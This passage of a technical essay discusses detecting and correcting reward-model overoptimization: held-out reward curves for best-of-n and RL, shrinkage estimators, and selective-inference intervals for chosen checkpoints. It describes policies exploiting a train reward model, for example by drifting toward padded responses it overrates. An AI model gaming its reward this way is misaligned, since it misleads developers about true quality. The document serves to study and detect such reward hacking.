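Arbitrary constants that differ between prompts will distort the curve unless we estimate it separately for each prompt, or at least replace train scores with ranks within each prompt and center the held-out scores.

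For best-of-n the prediction is exact, apart from sampling error. Best-of-n looks only at train scores and has no preference among responses with the same score, so the winner's held-out score averages $m_x(s)$. If $u$ is a response's rank by train score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, the expected held-out score is

$$\int_0^1 m_x(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

The weighted sum from *WebGPT* estimates the same quantity from a finite sample. The shape of the curve can reveal something new here, although step 4 can't. In the running example, with half of the error variance shared, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.75. If the upper end were flat, more draws would have stopped helping, and if it were falling, more draws would eventually lower the held-out score. In Wahi's example, true reward rises and then falls as train score increases (0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1), and the fall is visible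 in the base policy's outputs before any optimization.

A reward model's accuracy on the best responses matters most because strong optimization concentrates there. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that if a reward model misorders only the best responses, the resulting policy performs fine at small KL distances, but its win rate collapses as the distance grows. A reward model that ranks the top 10% of responses correctly and misjudges the rest does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate distances.

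The upper end is also where the base policy produces the fewest responses. A sample of 100 outputs in Wahi's example would contain no e 61% of the time. Even with $10n$ responses to a prompt, only about ten are in the top $1/n$, where the best-of-n winner usually falls. Averaging ranked curves over many prompts helps, but may make a drop on only a few prompts hard to see.

A held-out reward curve that rises to the end doesn't rule out exploitation. If the training reward model overrates length and the held-out model doesn't, exploitation may only make the curve less steep.

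For reinforcement learning, the comparison in step 4 becomes informative. The policy that exactly maximizes reward minus a KL penalty would match the prediction, because two responses with equal train scores keep the same relative probability. Real training adjusts weights that affect many responses at once, so it can change which responses the policy gives at a particular score. Suppose half of the base policy's responses with a train score of 2 are concise and get a held-out score of 1.8. The other half are padded and get 1.0. The prediction at that score is 1.4. If training makes 80% of such responses padded, the actual average is 1.16. We can measure the shortfall as

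$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[m_x(r_1(x,y)) - r_2(x,y)\big],$$

which is 0.24 here. Selection on the train score can't explain a shortfall like this. It suggests that the policy has moved toward a kind of response that the train model overrates more than the held-out model does. As with any held-out score, part of the shortfall may be an accident of one held-out model, so it's worth repeating the test with another if possible.

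An early shortfall doesn't necessarily mean a bad final policy. When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n at equal train scores, reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at first but later reached a higher peak.

### Precedents and limits

The calculation by Langevin and colleagues for drug molecules was an early version of this test. For language models, the closest precedent to the best-of-n part is HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). HedgeTune treats true reward as a function of train-score rank and finds the $n$ at which true reward under best-of-n peaks, by setting the derivative of the integral above to zero. It needs true or gold scores for a sample of responses. Our version uses a held-out model's scores instead, so it misses errors that the held-out model shares with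 the train model.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true reward can change as $n$ grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that it can change direction at most once for any bounded true reward, which seems too strong. Suppose four outputs, from lowest to highest train score, have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.49, 0.0099 and 0.0001 and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. True reward is then 0.49 at $n = 1$, 0.90 at $n = 10$, 0.10 at $n = 1{,}000$ and almost 1 at $n = 100{,}000$, so it changes direction twice. The claim does hold if the curve of true reward against train score changes direction at most once. Without that assumption, a developer who finds one peak can't infer what happens at much larger $n$.

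The reinforcement learning part resembles an audit by Landesberg and Narayan (2025) in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They estimated how a cheap judge's scores relate to a stronger judge's scores on a base policy's responses, then tested whether that relationship held on average for other policies. It held for three policies and failed for one instructed to be unhelpful, whose responses scored 0.31 lower than predicted. None of these policies was trained against the cheap judge, so the audit hasn't yet been tested on the problem it would need to solve here. Their method also assumes that the stronger judge's score never falls as the cheap judge's score rises. We can't assume this, because it would hide the drop at high scores that the test is meant to detect.

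The test's main weakness is that reinforcement learning can push train scores above any in the base sample. If the base policy's scores are normally distributed, only about one response in 32,000 scores at least four standard deviations above the mean. The curve has no data there, and extending it as a straight line would assume that the change we want to detect doesn't happen. A developer should at least report what share of the optimized policy's responses score higher than every base response to the same prompt, and restrict the test to the others.

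Snapshots from training partly solve this problem. We can estimate the curve from one snapshot's responses and use it to predict the held-out score of the next, instead of comparing the final policy with the base policy. Neighboring snapshots should have more similar scores, so we have data for the part of the curve we use in the prediction. The prediction is still exact for a policy that only selects on train score, because moving to a weaker KL penalty again changes probabilities according to train score alone. But each comparison covers only a small step, so a shortfall that builds up slowly may be too small to detect in any one comparison.

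## Can shrinkage recover the true score?

For best-of-n, a developer can use the base policy's responses to estimate how much of a high train score to expect from luck, and so can correct the score as well as test it. The standard correction is shrinkage, which moves each noisy estimate toward the average of its group, and moves it further when the estimates are less reliable.

### The normal case

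Suppose the true values $\mu_i$ of a group of options follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $A$. Each estimate $z_i$ equals the true value plus an independent normal error with variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule combines the distribution of true values (the prior) with the estimate to give a new distribution for $\mu_i$ (the posterior). The posterior is also normal, with

$$E[\mu_i \mid z_i] = m + \frac{A}{A+\sigma^2}\,(z_i - m), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\mu_i \mid z_i] = \frac{A\sigma^2}{A+\sigma^2}.$$

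The fraction in the first formula is the reliability. In the running example it is one half, so the winner's expected score of 2.50 shrinks to its expected true reward of 1.25. The posterior variance is 0.5, so a winner's true reward still varies around its shrunken score with a standard deviation of 0.71.

If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinkage changes the reported numbers but not the ranking. It can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. In the earlier example, five good responses have precise scores and five bad ones have very noisy scores. The true rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 2.25, so the reliability is 0.98 for the good responses and 0.02 for the bad ones. A bad response that scores 15 shrinks to about −0.2, while a good response that scores 1 shrinks only to 0.97, so the good one now ranks higher. The formula is approximate here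 because the true rewards aren't normally distributed. The developer also has to know which scores are noisy, perhaps from how much several reward models disagree about each response.

### Does the posterior need a further correction for selection?

The shrinkage formula doesn't contain $n$, so a score of 2.50 shrinks to 1.25 whether the response was the best of 16 or the only one drawn. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a Bayesian, unlike a classical statistician, doesn't need to adjust for having picked the top result. The posterior already takes all the data into account, and the choice of response depends only on the data, so knowing that a response came out on top adds no information.

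*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates the argument with simulated drug treatments. The true effects had a variance of 1 and the measurement errors a variance of 4, so the reliability was 0.2. Each run had ten treatments. Senn picked one at random in 500 runs and the one with the highest measured effect in another 500. A line fitted to predict true effect from measured effect had a slope of 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measured effects, so shrinkage lowered them more, but the same rule worked for both groups.

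*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, states a similar result for A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to random groups of users. If the company's prior is correct, the posterior mean is an unbiased estimate of the total effect of the features it launches, even though it launches only those that tested well.

The argument depends heavily on having the right prior. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that a fully specified prior is equivalent to having already seen the true effects of thousands of treatments. Nine more noisy measurements add almost nothing to that, so the other treatments in the simulation don't matter.

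The other treatments do matter when the group's average is uncertain. Senn's 2008 paper also considers treatments from one chemical class, whose members share an unknown average. Suppose the error variance is 0.5, the top treatment has a measured effect of 3 and the others average 1. The simple prior gives a posterior mean of 2 for the top treatment, however many others there are. If all members of the class have the same true effect, the posterior mean is 1.27 with five treatments and 1.01 with 100. If three-quarters of the variance in true effects lies within classes, it is 2.08 with five treatments and 2.19 with 100, because the other treatments' results are evidence that the whole class is better than expected.

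With reward models, the responses to one prompt are like the members of a chemical class. Some prompts are easier to answer well than others, and the scores for each prompt also include an arbitrary constant, so it makes sense to shrink a score toward the average for its own prompt.

Dawid's argument doesn't justify ignoring data about the chosen option. Senn gives the example of splitting 200 measurements of one treatment into ten samples and reporting the highest sample mean. A Bayesian has to use the other nine samples too, because they measure the same treatment. Likewise, a developer who scores one response with ten reward models can't shrink the highest score and ignore the rest.

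In a comment on the 2013 article, Dawid warned that selection can greatly increase the effect of a wrong prior. In the running example, a developer who assumes a reliability of 0.6 instead of 0.5 is still right on average for unselected responses, because their mean score is zero. But the developer's average estimate of the true score is 1.50 instead of 1.25 for the best of 16 responses, and 2.75 instead of 2.29 for the best of 1,000.

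### Estimating the amount of shrinkage

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data. The James–Stein estimator, from 1961, is the classic example. For at least four estimates whose errors are independent and normal with the same known variance $\sigma^2$, the version that shrinks toward the group mean is

$$\hat\mu_i = \bar z + \left(1 - \frac{(n-3)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_j (z_j - \bar z)^2}\right)(z_i - \bar z).$$

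If the true values are normally distributed, the fraction averages exactly $\sigma^2/(A+\sigma^2)$, the unreliable share of the variance. The factor $n-3$ makes this average exact. Even without a prior, the estimator has lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are.

The guarantee covers the total error, so the estimate for a single response can get worse. Suppose 15 responses have a true reward of 0, one has a true reward of 5, and the errors have a variance of 1. If the best response scores exactly 5, the estimator lowers it to about 3.4. This weakness matters for best-of-n because its purpose is to find unusually good responses.

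Tweedie's formula avoids assuming any particular shape for the prior:

$$E[\mu \mid z] = z + \sigma^2\, \frac{d}{dz} \log f(z),$$

where $f$ is the density of the estimates across all options. To derive it, write $f(z) = \int g(\mu)\,\phi_\sigma(z-\mu)\,d\mu$, with $g$ the unknown prior and $\phi_\sigma$ the normal density of the errors. Differentiating $\phi_\sigma(z-\mu)$ with respect to $z$ multiplies it by $(\mu - z)/\sigma^2$. Therefore

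$$f'(z) = f(z)\,\frac{E[\mu \mid z] - z}{\sigma^2},$$

and rearranging gives the formula.

Bradley Efron's paper *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) presents the formula as a simple way to correct the largest of many estimates. The density usually falls at high scores, so the slope of $\log f$ is negative there and the formula lowers the estimate. If the density falls steeply, many more options have slightly lower scores, and a high score is more likely to belong to one of those options whose score was raised by random error.

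Tweedie's formula can give very different estimates from linear shrinkage. Suppose 90% of responses have a true reward of 0 and the other 10% have a true reward of 3, with an error variance of 1.

| Score | Straight-line shrinkage | Tweedie's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| 2.5 | 1.28 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.99 |

A response that scores 4 almost certainly belongs to the good 10%. Tweedie's formula lowers its score to just under 3, while linear shrinkage cuts it by about half.

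The formula still requires normal errors with a known variance, and enough data to estimate $f$. Geneticists use it to correct estimates for very large numbers of genetic variants. To fit the density, they first divide the range of estimates into intervals of equal width, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes. A developer could get a large sample by pooling centered scores from many prompts, if the density and the noise are similar across prompts. But best-of-n winners have scores in the range where data are scarcest and the slope of a fitted curve is least certain.

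### How online experiments use it

Companies that run A/B tests have most of what they need to apply shrinkage. The error in a test comes mainly from which users happened to be in it, so a company can calculate $\sigma^2$ from the outcomes. It may also have results from hundreds of earlier tests to use as a prior.

Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied the bias in the total measured effect of launched features. Suppose a company launches a feature with true effect $\mu$ whenever its estimate exceeds a threshold $c$. Counting the overstatement as zero if the feature doesn't launch, the expected overstatement is

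$$\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is again the standard normal density. For a useless feature with $\sigma = 1$ and $c = 1.96$, this is only 0.058, because the feature has a 2.5% chance of launching. If it does launch, the average overstatement is 2.34.

The formula requires $\mu$, which is unknown. If we substitute the feature's own estimate, the average correction for a useless feature is 0.108, almost twice what it should be. For a feature whose true effect equals the threshold, the correction is about 30% too small. The statistician Andrew Gelman recommended multilevel models in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, a blog post replying to a reader who doubted that Airbnb's correction was very effective. These models estimate all the effects together and shrink each one according to how much the effects vary. *Breaking the Winner's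 Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian correction for large experimentation platforms.

### Choosing what to correct

The best correction depends on what the decision maker wants to know. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish three quantities. In the running example, the response with the highest true reward out of 16 has an average true reward of 1.77, while the one with the highest train score has an average true reward of 1.25.

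| Quantity | Definition | Average in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective winner's curse | The winner's score minus the winner's true value | 1.25 |
| Global winner's curse | The winner's score minus the true value of the best option | 0.73 |
| Regret | The true value of the best option minus that of the winner | 0.52 |

The selective winner's curse minus the global one always equals the regret. Correct shrinkage lowers the score to 1.25 and removes the selective winner's curse on average. But it leaves a global winner's curse of −0.52, because the corrected score is lower than the true value of the best response. A developer who wants to know how good the chosen policy is should correct the selective version.

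Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants. The simplest option, the plug-in estimate, is the winner's uncorrected average. Cross-fitting uses one half of the data to choose a winner and the other half to estimate its value, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. A bootstrap correction estimates the bias by resampling the data many times, then subtracts it. The table shows which method they recommend for each purpose. The first column gives the true difference between the treatments, divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

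| True difference | Selective bias | Global bias | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Plug-in |
| 0.8 | Plug-in | Plug-in | Plug-in |

Empirical Bayes shrinkage isn't the top choice for reducing bias in any row. With only two treatments, it has to estimate the spread of true effects from a single difference. If the two averages are less than about 1.4 standard errors apart, the estimated spread is zero and both treatments get the same estimate.

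Shrinkage did better in simulations that imitated Optimizely, a commercial A/B testing platform, where 82% of the variations had no effect. It had the lowest mean squared error when there were few variations. As the number of variations rose toward ten, its bias compared more favorably with that of other methods, but bootstrap corrections had lower mean squared error.

Correction can also make an estimate less useful. If one treatment is clearly better, the raw estimate is already nearly right, so correcting it mostly adds noise, and shrinkage may pull a real winner's estimate down too far. A company deciding whether to replace its current product may find the corrected estimate too uncertain to show that the winner is better. Some bootstrap methods also overcorrected when the treatments were nearly tied.

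Splitting the data can lead to worse choices too. With 50 people per treatment and a true difference of half a standard deviation, someone who uses all the data picks the worse treatment 0.6% of the time. Choosing with half the data raises that to 3.9% and makes the expected regret about six times as large. Shrinkage avoids this problem because it lets us choose with all the data and correct the estimate afterward. But a better estimate doesn't guarantee better choices. In their self-improvement experiments, Hu and Tang found that shrinkage made the winners' measured advantages more accurate, but over whole runs, rules based on it did no better than accepting the best-scoring rewrite.

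### Reliability from two reward models

A reward model's score doesn't come with a known error variance. Psychologists faced a similar problem with mental tests, and estimated a test's reliability by giving people two equivalent versions and correlating the scores. Two reward models trained on separate halves of the data look like two versions of the same test. If they have equal variances and all the components are uncorrelated, their correlation on the base policy's responses is

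$$c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(e)},$$

where $r$ is true reward, $b$ is shared error and $e$ is split-specific error.

In the running example, these variances are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the correlation is 0.75. The true reliability is only 0.5, because shared error is noise but is treated as signal in the correlation. Shrinking 2.50 by the correlation gives 1.88. This is the held-out score, not the true reward of 1.25, because the correlation is also the slope of the line that predicts held-out scores from train scores.

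Tweedie's formula and the James–Stein estimator have the same problem. Comparing the two models' scores estimates only the variance of the split-specific error, which is 0.5, while the full error variance is 1. With $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, Tweedie's formula also multiplies the score by 0.75. If the two models shared all their error, their scores would have a correlation of 1 and shrinkage would leave the score at 2.50.

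Developers can make a similar mistake when comparing whole policies if they treat variation between prompts as the only source of noise, as in an A/B test. Suppose the policies' true gains have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the train model's split-specific error shifts each policy's average score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A developer who scores 1,000 prompts could then estimate the reliability at about 0.98, when the correct figure is 0.68 even without any shared error.

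Shrinkage can still help with the half-data problem. Instead of reserving one reward model for evaluation, a developer can average the two models' scores and run best-of-n on the average. Averaging halves the variance of the split-specific error. The share of the new score's variance that comes from $r + b$ is then

$$\frac{2c}{1+c},$$

a result that psychologists know as the Spearman–Brown formula. For a correlation of 0.75 it gives 0.857. The best of 16 responses has an expected average score of 2.34, which shrinks to 2.00. That is what a third reward model from the same recipe would give the response on average, so shrinkage has removed the selection bias without another split. The choice is also better, because the expected true reward rises from 1.25 to 1.33.

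This method leaves no held-out model to check the answer, and it assumes a linear relationship between the scores. It also applies only to best-of-n, not to reinforcement learning. 2.00 still overstates the true reward by 50%. To get the true value, 1.33, the developer would have to multiply the average score by 0.57, the slope of true reward on that score. The developer can't estimate this slope from the reward models' scores alone, but could estimate it from human ratings of the base policy's responses, even noisy ones, as long as the raters' errors were unrelated to the reward models' errors.

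## Can selective inference give honest intervals for a chosen policy?

Shrinkage gives a single corrected estimate whose accuracy depends on the prior. Selective inference aims for a confidence interval that contains the chosen option's true value with a stated probability, whatever the true values are. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that we decided what to measure before seeing the data. A developer who scores several policies and reports an interval for the best one breaks this assumption, because the scores determined which policy the interval describes.

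In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) simulated choosing neighborhoods by estimated economic mobility in the 50 largest US commuting zones. Empirical Bayes intervals based on a normal prior contained the true value from 1% to over 80% of the time, depending on the zone. Coverage tended to be lower where the normal prior fitted the neighborhoods badly.

### Ten equally good checkpoints

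Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints, which are snapshots of a policy during training, and keeps the one that a held-out reward model scores highest. All ten have a true gain of 0.50 over the base policy. The developer scores each on its own random sample of 225 prompts, and the gain varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5, so each average has a standard error of 0.1. A typical set of scores, from highest to lowest, is

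$$0.65,\ 0.60,\ 0.57,\ 0.54,\ 0.51,\ 0.49,\ 0.46,\ 0.43,\ 0.40,\ 0.35.$$

The winner's score is too high by 0.15 on average, which is $\kappa_{10} \approx 1.54$ times the standard error. The usual 95% interval is 0.65 ± 0.196, or 0.45 to 0.85, which happens to contain 0.50. But the highest of ten scores is more than 1.96 standard errors too high 22% of the time, so the interval's coverage is only 78%. With 100 tied checkpoints, coverage would be 8%.

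### Conditioning on the choice

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, derived a correction for the lasso, a regression method that decides which variables to include. They showed that the lasso selects a particular set of variables, with particular coefficient signs, exactly when the data satisfy a list of linear inequalities. For choosing the highest-scoring of ten checkpoints, the list has nine inequalities. If $y_j$ is the score of checkpoint $j$, checkpoint 1 wins exactly when $y_j \le y_1$ for each of the other nine.

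The next step is to separate the data into the number of interest, $y_1$, and a part that is independent of it, which here is the other nine scores. If we hold those nine fixed, the inequalities require only that $y_1$ be at least as high as the runner-up's score $\ell$. Without selection, $y_1$ would follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Given that checkpoint 1 won, it follows the part of that curve above $\ell$, scaled up so that the total probability is one. This is a truncated normal distribution, and

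$$P(Y_1 \ge y \mid \text{checkpoint 1 won},\ \ell) = \frac{Q\big((y-\mu)/\sigma\big)}{Q\big((\ell-\mu)/\sigma\big)}, \qquad Q(z) = 1 - \Phi(z).$$

If $\mu$ is the true value, this probability, evaluated at the observed score, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The 95% interval therefore contains every $\mu$ for which the probability is between 0.025 and 0.975. The $\mu$ for which it is 0.5 is a median-unbiased estimate, which is too high as often as it is too low.

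With a winning score of 0.65 and a runner-up at 0.60, the estimate is 0.54 and the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.83. The interval is wider because it provides conditional coverage, meaning that among repetitions in which checkpoint 1 wins, it contains checkpoint 1's true value 95% of the time. The same holds for every other checkpoint when it wins.

The numerator above is the winner's ordinary one-sided p-value, and the denominator is the runner-up's. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) uses this form, in which the winner passes a test at level $\alpha$ only if its p-value is below $\alpha$ times the next smallest. To test whether the winning checkpoint improves on the base policy, we set $\mu = 0$. The two p-values are then about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ and $10^{-9}$, and their ratio is 0.04, so the conditional test barely detects an improvement even though all ten scores are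 at least 3.5 standard errors above zero. This happens because the method uses the runner-up's score only as a cutoff, and a higher cutoff makes the winner's conditional p-value larger.

Near-ties are much worse. If the winner leads by a small amount $\delta$, an approximation in *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) puts the lower end of the 95% interval at about

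$$\ell - \frac{3.69\,\sigma^2}{\delta} + \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

If the runner-up scores 0.64, the lower end of the conditional interval drops to about −3.0. Among ten equally good checkpoints, the winner leads by 0.01 or less about one time in seven. Andrews and colleagues cite a theorem by Kivaranovic and Leeb which implies that the average length of these intervals is infinite. When the winner is clear, though, the conditional interval is nearly the same as the uncorrected one. If the other nine checkpoints had all scored 0.35, it would be 0.45 to 0.85.

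### Intervals that are right on average

A developer may settle for unconditional coverage, which means the interval contains the winner's true value in 95% of all repetitions, whichever checkpoint wins. The simplest way to get it is a projection interval. We widen the intervals for all ten checkpoints until there is a 95% chance that all ten contain their true values. The winner's interval is one of the ten, so its coverage is at least 95%. For ten independent scores, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.80, and the winner's interval becomes 0.37 to 0.93.

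A projection interval stays valid however the developer chose the checkpoint, even if the developer rejected the top scorer after reading some of its responses. But it is still centered on the inflated 0.65, and its width accounts for all ten checkpoints even if nine are plainly worse.

The hybrid interval of Andrews and colleagues combines projection and conditioning. It starts from a 99.5% projection interval, here 0.30 to 1.00, and then does the conditional calculation assuming the true value lies inside it. The winner's score must now be within 3.48 standard errors of $\mu$ as well as above $\ell$. The assumption fails at most 0.5% of the time, so to keep 95% coverage overall, the cutoffs change from 0.025 and 0.975 to about 0.0226 and 0.9774. In the example the estimate is still 0.54, but the interval is 0.31 to 0.84. A near-tie can't make the interval extremely wide, because it never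 extends beyond the 99.5% projection interval.

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a "zoom correction" that concentrates on serious competitors. An option far below the best could win only through an enormous error, so the method spends almost none of the permitted 5% error rate on it. Let $\Delta_j$ be the winner's lead over option $j$, and $S(r)$ the probability that an error is larger than $r$ in either direction. In the version that makes no assumption about how the errors depend on each other, the distance $r$ from the winner's score down to the lower end solves

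$$\sum_j S\!\left(\max\left\{r,\ \frac{\Delta_j - r}{3}\right\}\right) = 0.05.$$

When all the options are close, every term is $S(r)$ and the method gives the same interval as dividing the 5% equally among them. When the winner is far ahead, only its own term matters and the interval approaches the uncorrected one. But with ten checkpoints, the lower end starts to move only when at least one of them trails the winner by more than 1.12, or 11 standard errors.

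The table shows each method's results for the ten scores above. The last column gives the width if the winner had scored 0.65 and the other nine 0.35.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Width | Width with a clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Conditional | 0.54 | −0.10 to 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Projection | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
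| Hybrid | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Zoom | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Half for choosing, half for reporting | 0.50 on average | 0.22 to 0.78 on average | 0.55 | 0.55 |

James–Stein shrinkage toward the group mean would give 0.52, closer to the truth than the conditional and hybrid estimates, because it uses all ten scores to estimate how much the checkpoints differ, and they hardly differ.

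The zoom correction looks unimpressive here because the example meets the assumptions of the conditional and hybrid methods, which need normal errors with known variances and correlations. The zoom correction needs only a limit on how often large errors occur. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) tried conditional methods on data that were only approximately normal and found that the intervals were much shorter but had too little coverage in smaller samples.

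Real checkpoints usually answer the same prompts, so their errors are positively correlated. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the overstatement in the example to 0.08. All these methods can account for such correlations if the developer estimates them.

### Which guarantee should a developer want?

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, argue for conditional coverage. They simulated one candidate with a true value of 4 and others with a true value of 0, all measured with a standard error of 1. Widened 90% projection intervals covered the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won, so someone relying on them would be overconfident in those cases.

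Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method unless there is a specific reason to want conditional coverage, which made the intervals much wider in their neighborhood data. They estimated how many percentile points higher children's adult incomes were in the selected neighborhoods than in those where families with housing vouchers lived. The average estimates were 12.25 without correction, 10.27 with the hybrid method and 8.19 with the conditional method, and the average interval widths were 1.13, 3.58 and 21.46, respectively. The hybrid method seems the better default for checkpoints, because neighboring snapshots from one run often score almost the same.

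A corrected interval can also help explain a disappointing result. JOBSTART, a job-training experiment at 13 US sites, found that the program in San Jose had raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. A follow-up study of attempts to copy that program at 12 new sites found a loss of $1,135. Andrews and colleagues calculated a forecast interval, which would contain the follow-up result 95% of the time if the true effect had stayed the same. It included only positive values, so the winner's curse can't explain the failure by itself. San Jose's estimate was so far above the other sites' that correcting it for selection changed it by at most $3. If a developer's chosen checkpoint does worse in a second evaluation, a forecast interval could likewise help show whether the winner's curse alone explains the drop.

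### Dividing the information

Fisher information measures how much data reveal about an unknown value. For a normally distributed score with a known standard error, it equals one over the standard error squared, so each checkpoint's score, with a standard error of 0.1, carries 100 units. Every method must split these units between choosing a checkpoint and estimating its value.

With sample splitting, the developer chooses a checkpoint using half of the prompts and reports its average on the other half, which leaves 50 prompts for each step. The reported score is right on average, but its standard error is 0.14. Choosing with less data does no harm in this example because the checkpoints are equally good. In simulations based on JOBSTART, however, choosing with half of the data instead of all of it lowered the average effect at the chosen site by over 25%.

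Splitting doesn't work if the developer has only one number per checkpoint, such as an average that someone else reported. Data thinning can still divide that number in two. For a score $Y$ with standard error $\sigma$, pick a fraction $\epsilon$, draw random noise $\zeta$ with mean zero and variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2$, and set

$$Y_{\text{choose}} = \epsilon Y + \zeta, \qquad Y_{\text{report}} = (1-\epsilon)Y - \zeta.$$

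The covariance of the two parts is $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2 - \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\sigma^2 = 0$, and for normal variables this makes them independent. The developer picks the checkpoint with the highest first part and reports its second part divided by $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the reported value is as precise as it would be if the developer split the prompts in half. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, its standard error falls to 0.11, but the choice of checkpoint is noisier.

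Thinning requires the right standard error. If the true standard error is 0.2 and the developer adds noise suited to 0.1, the two parts are still correlated and two-thirds of the overstatement remains. As with shrinkage, this could easily happen if the standard error reflects only variation between prompts. Splitting the prompts has the same weakness, because one reward model scores both halves.

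Data thinning can't split a single win-or-loss verdict into two independent parts. Data fission allows dependent parts, as long as we know the distribution of the second given the first. For example, the developer could flip each verdict with a known probability, choose a checkpoint using the resulting noisy verdicts, and then analyze the original verdicts conditional on the noisy ones. This analysis works for any selection rule, but it can be difficult, and standard software doesn't handle it.

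| Method | Information for choosing | Information for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | All | Nearly all with a clear winner, almost none in a near-tie |
| Sample splitting | A share $\epsilon$ | $1-\epsilon$ on average |
| Data thinning | A share $\epsilon$ | Exactly $1-\epsilon$ |
| Data fission | Hard to set precisely | What remains once the first part is known |
| Data carving | A share $\epsilon$ | $1-\epsilon$, plus whatever the choice didn't use up |

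Splitting and thinning discard everything in the first part of the data except which policy won. Data carving recovers this information by choosing the policy with one part and then analyzing all the data, conditional on that choice. A related method adds noise to the scores when choosing but analyzes the original scores. Neufeld and colleagues report that a very small amount of noise makes the intervals drastically shorter than purely conditional ones. Unlike splitting and thinning, both methods require a mathematical description of how the policy was chosen.

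### Why a reinforcement-learning run doesn't fit

That need is what rules out most of these methods for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* (2026) gives the general formula. If a statistic $T$ has density $p(t)$ before selection, its density after selection is proportional to

$$p(t)\,L(t),$$

where $L(t)$ is the probability that the procedure would have made the same selection if $T$ had been $t$. For the ten checkpoints, with the other nine scores fixed, $L(t)$ is 1 when $t$ is above the runner-up's score and 0 when it is below.

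In a reinforcement-learning run, the selection is the final policy. To find $L(t)$, the developer would have to know which other errors in the train reward model would have led to the same policy. Training makes thousands of updates, each depending on the scores of newly sampled responses, and no list of inequalities describes the result. Simulation doesn't help much either, because the policy has billions of weights and a run with slightly different errors would almost certainly end at a different policy. The estimate of $L(t)$ would then be zero nearly everywhere.

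Projection intervals don't need $L(t)$, but they need a list of everything the procedure could have chosen. Nobody can list the policies that training might have reached, or say how the reward model's errors on them are correlated. The length of the list matters less, since even a million independent candidates would raise the multiplier only to 5.45. The normal approximation would also have to hold for extremely rare errors.

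Sample splitting works no matter how complicated the selection was, and training a held-out reward model already splits the preference data. The developer can then treat the saved checkpoints, or several finished runs, as a fixed list and use the hybrid method to correct for choosing among them by held-out score. If the developer chooses by train score instead, a correction for picking the best of ten would not remove the selection bias that built up within each run.

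### Correcting a continuous optimization

Some researchers have tried to calculate the selection bias of a continuous optimization directly. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, consider a decision-maker who adjusts parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average cost over $N$ data points. The cost on those same data is then usually too low as a forecast. For a smooth problem without constraints, the shortfall is approximately

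$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H^{-1}J\big),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected cost and $J$ is the average of each data point's gradient times its own transpose. The product measures how far a single data point moves the solution and how much that movement lowers the cost at the same point.

Estimating a mean by least squares gives a simple check of the formula. The loss from guessing $\theta$ when the outcome is $\xi$ is $(\theta - \xi)^2$, so $H = 2$ and $J = 4\sigma^2$, and the formula gives $2\sigma^2/N$. This is exactly the gap between the average squared error on the original data, $\sigma^2(1 - 1/N)$, and on new data, $\sigma^2(1 + 1/N)$. In a 40-dimensional portfolio problem with 100 data points, the criterion tracked the true loss closely enough to identify the best setting of a tuning parameter. It requires one optimization, whereas leave-one-out cross-validation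 requires one per data point.

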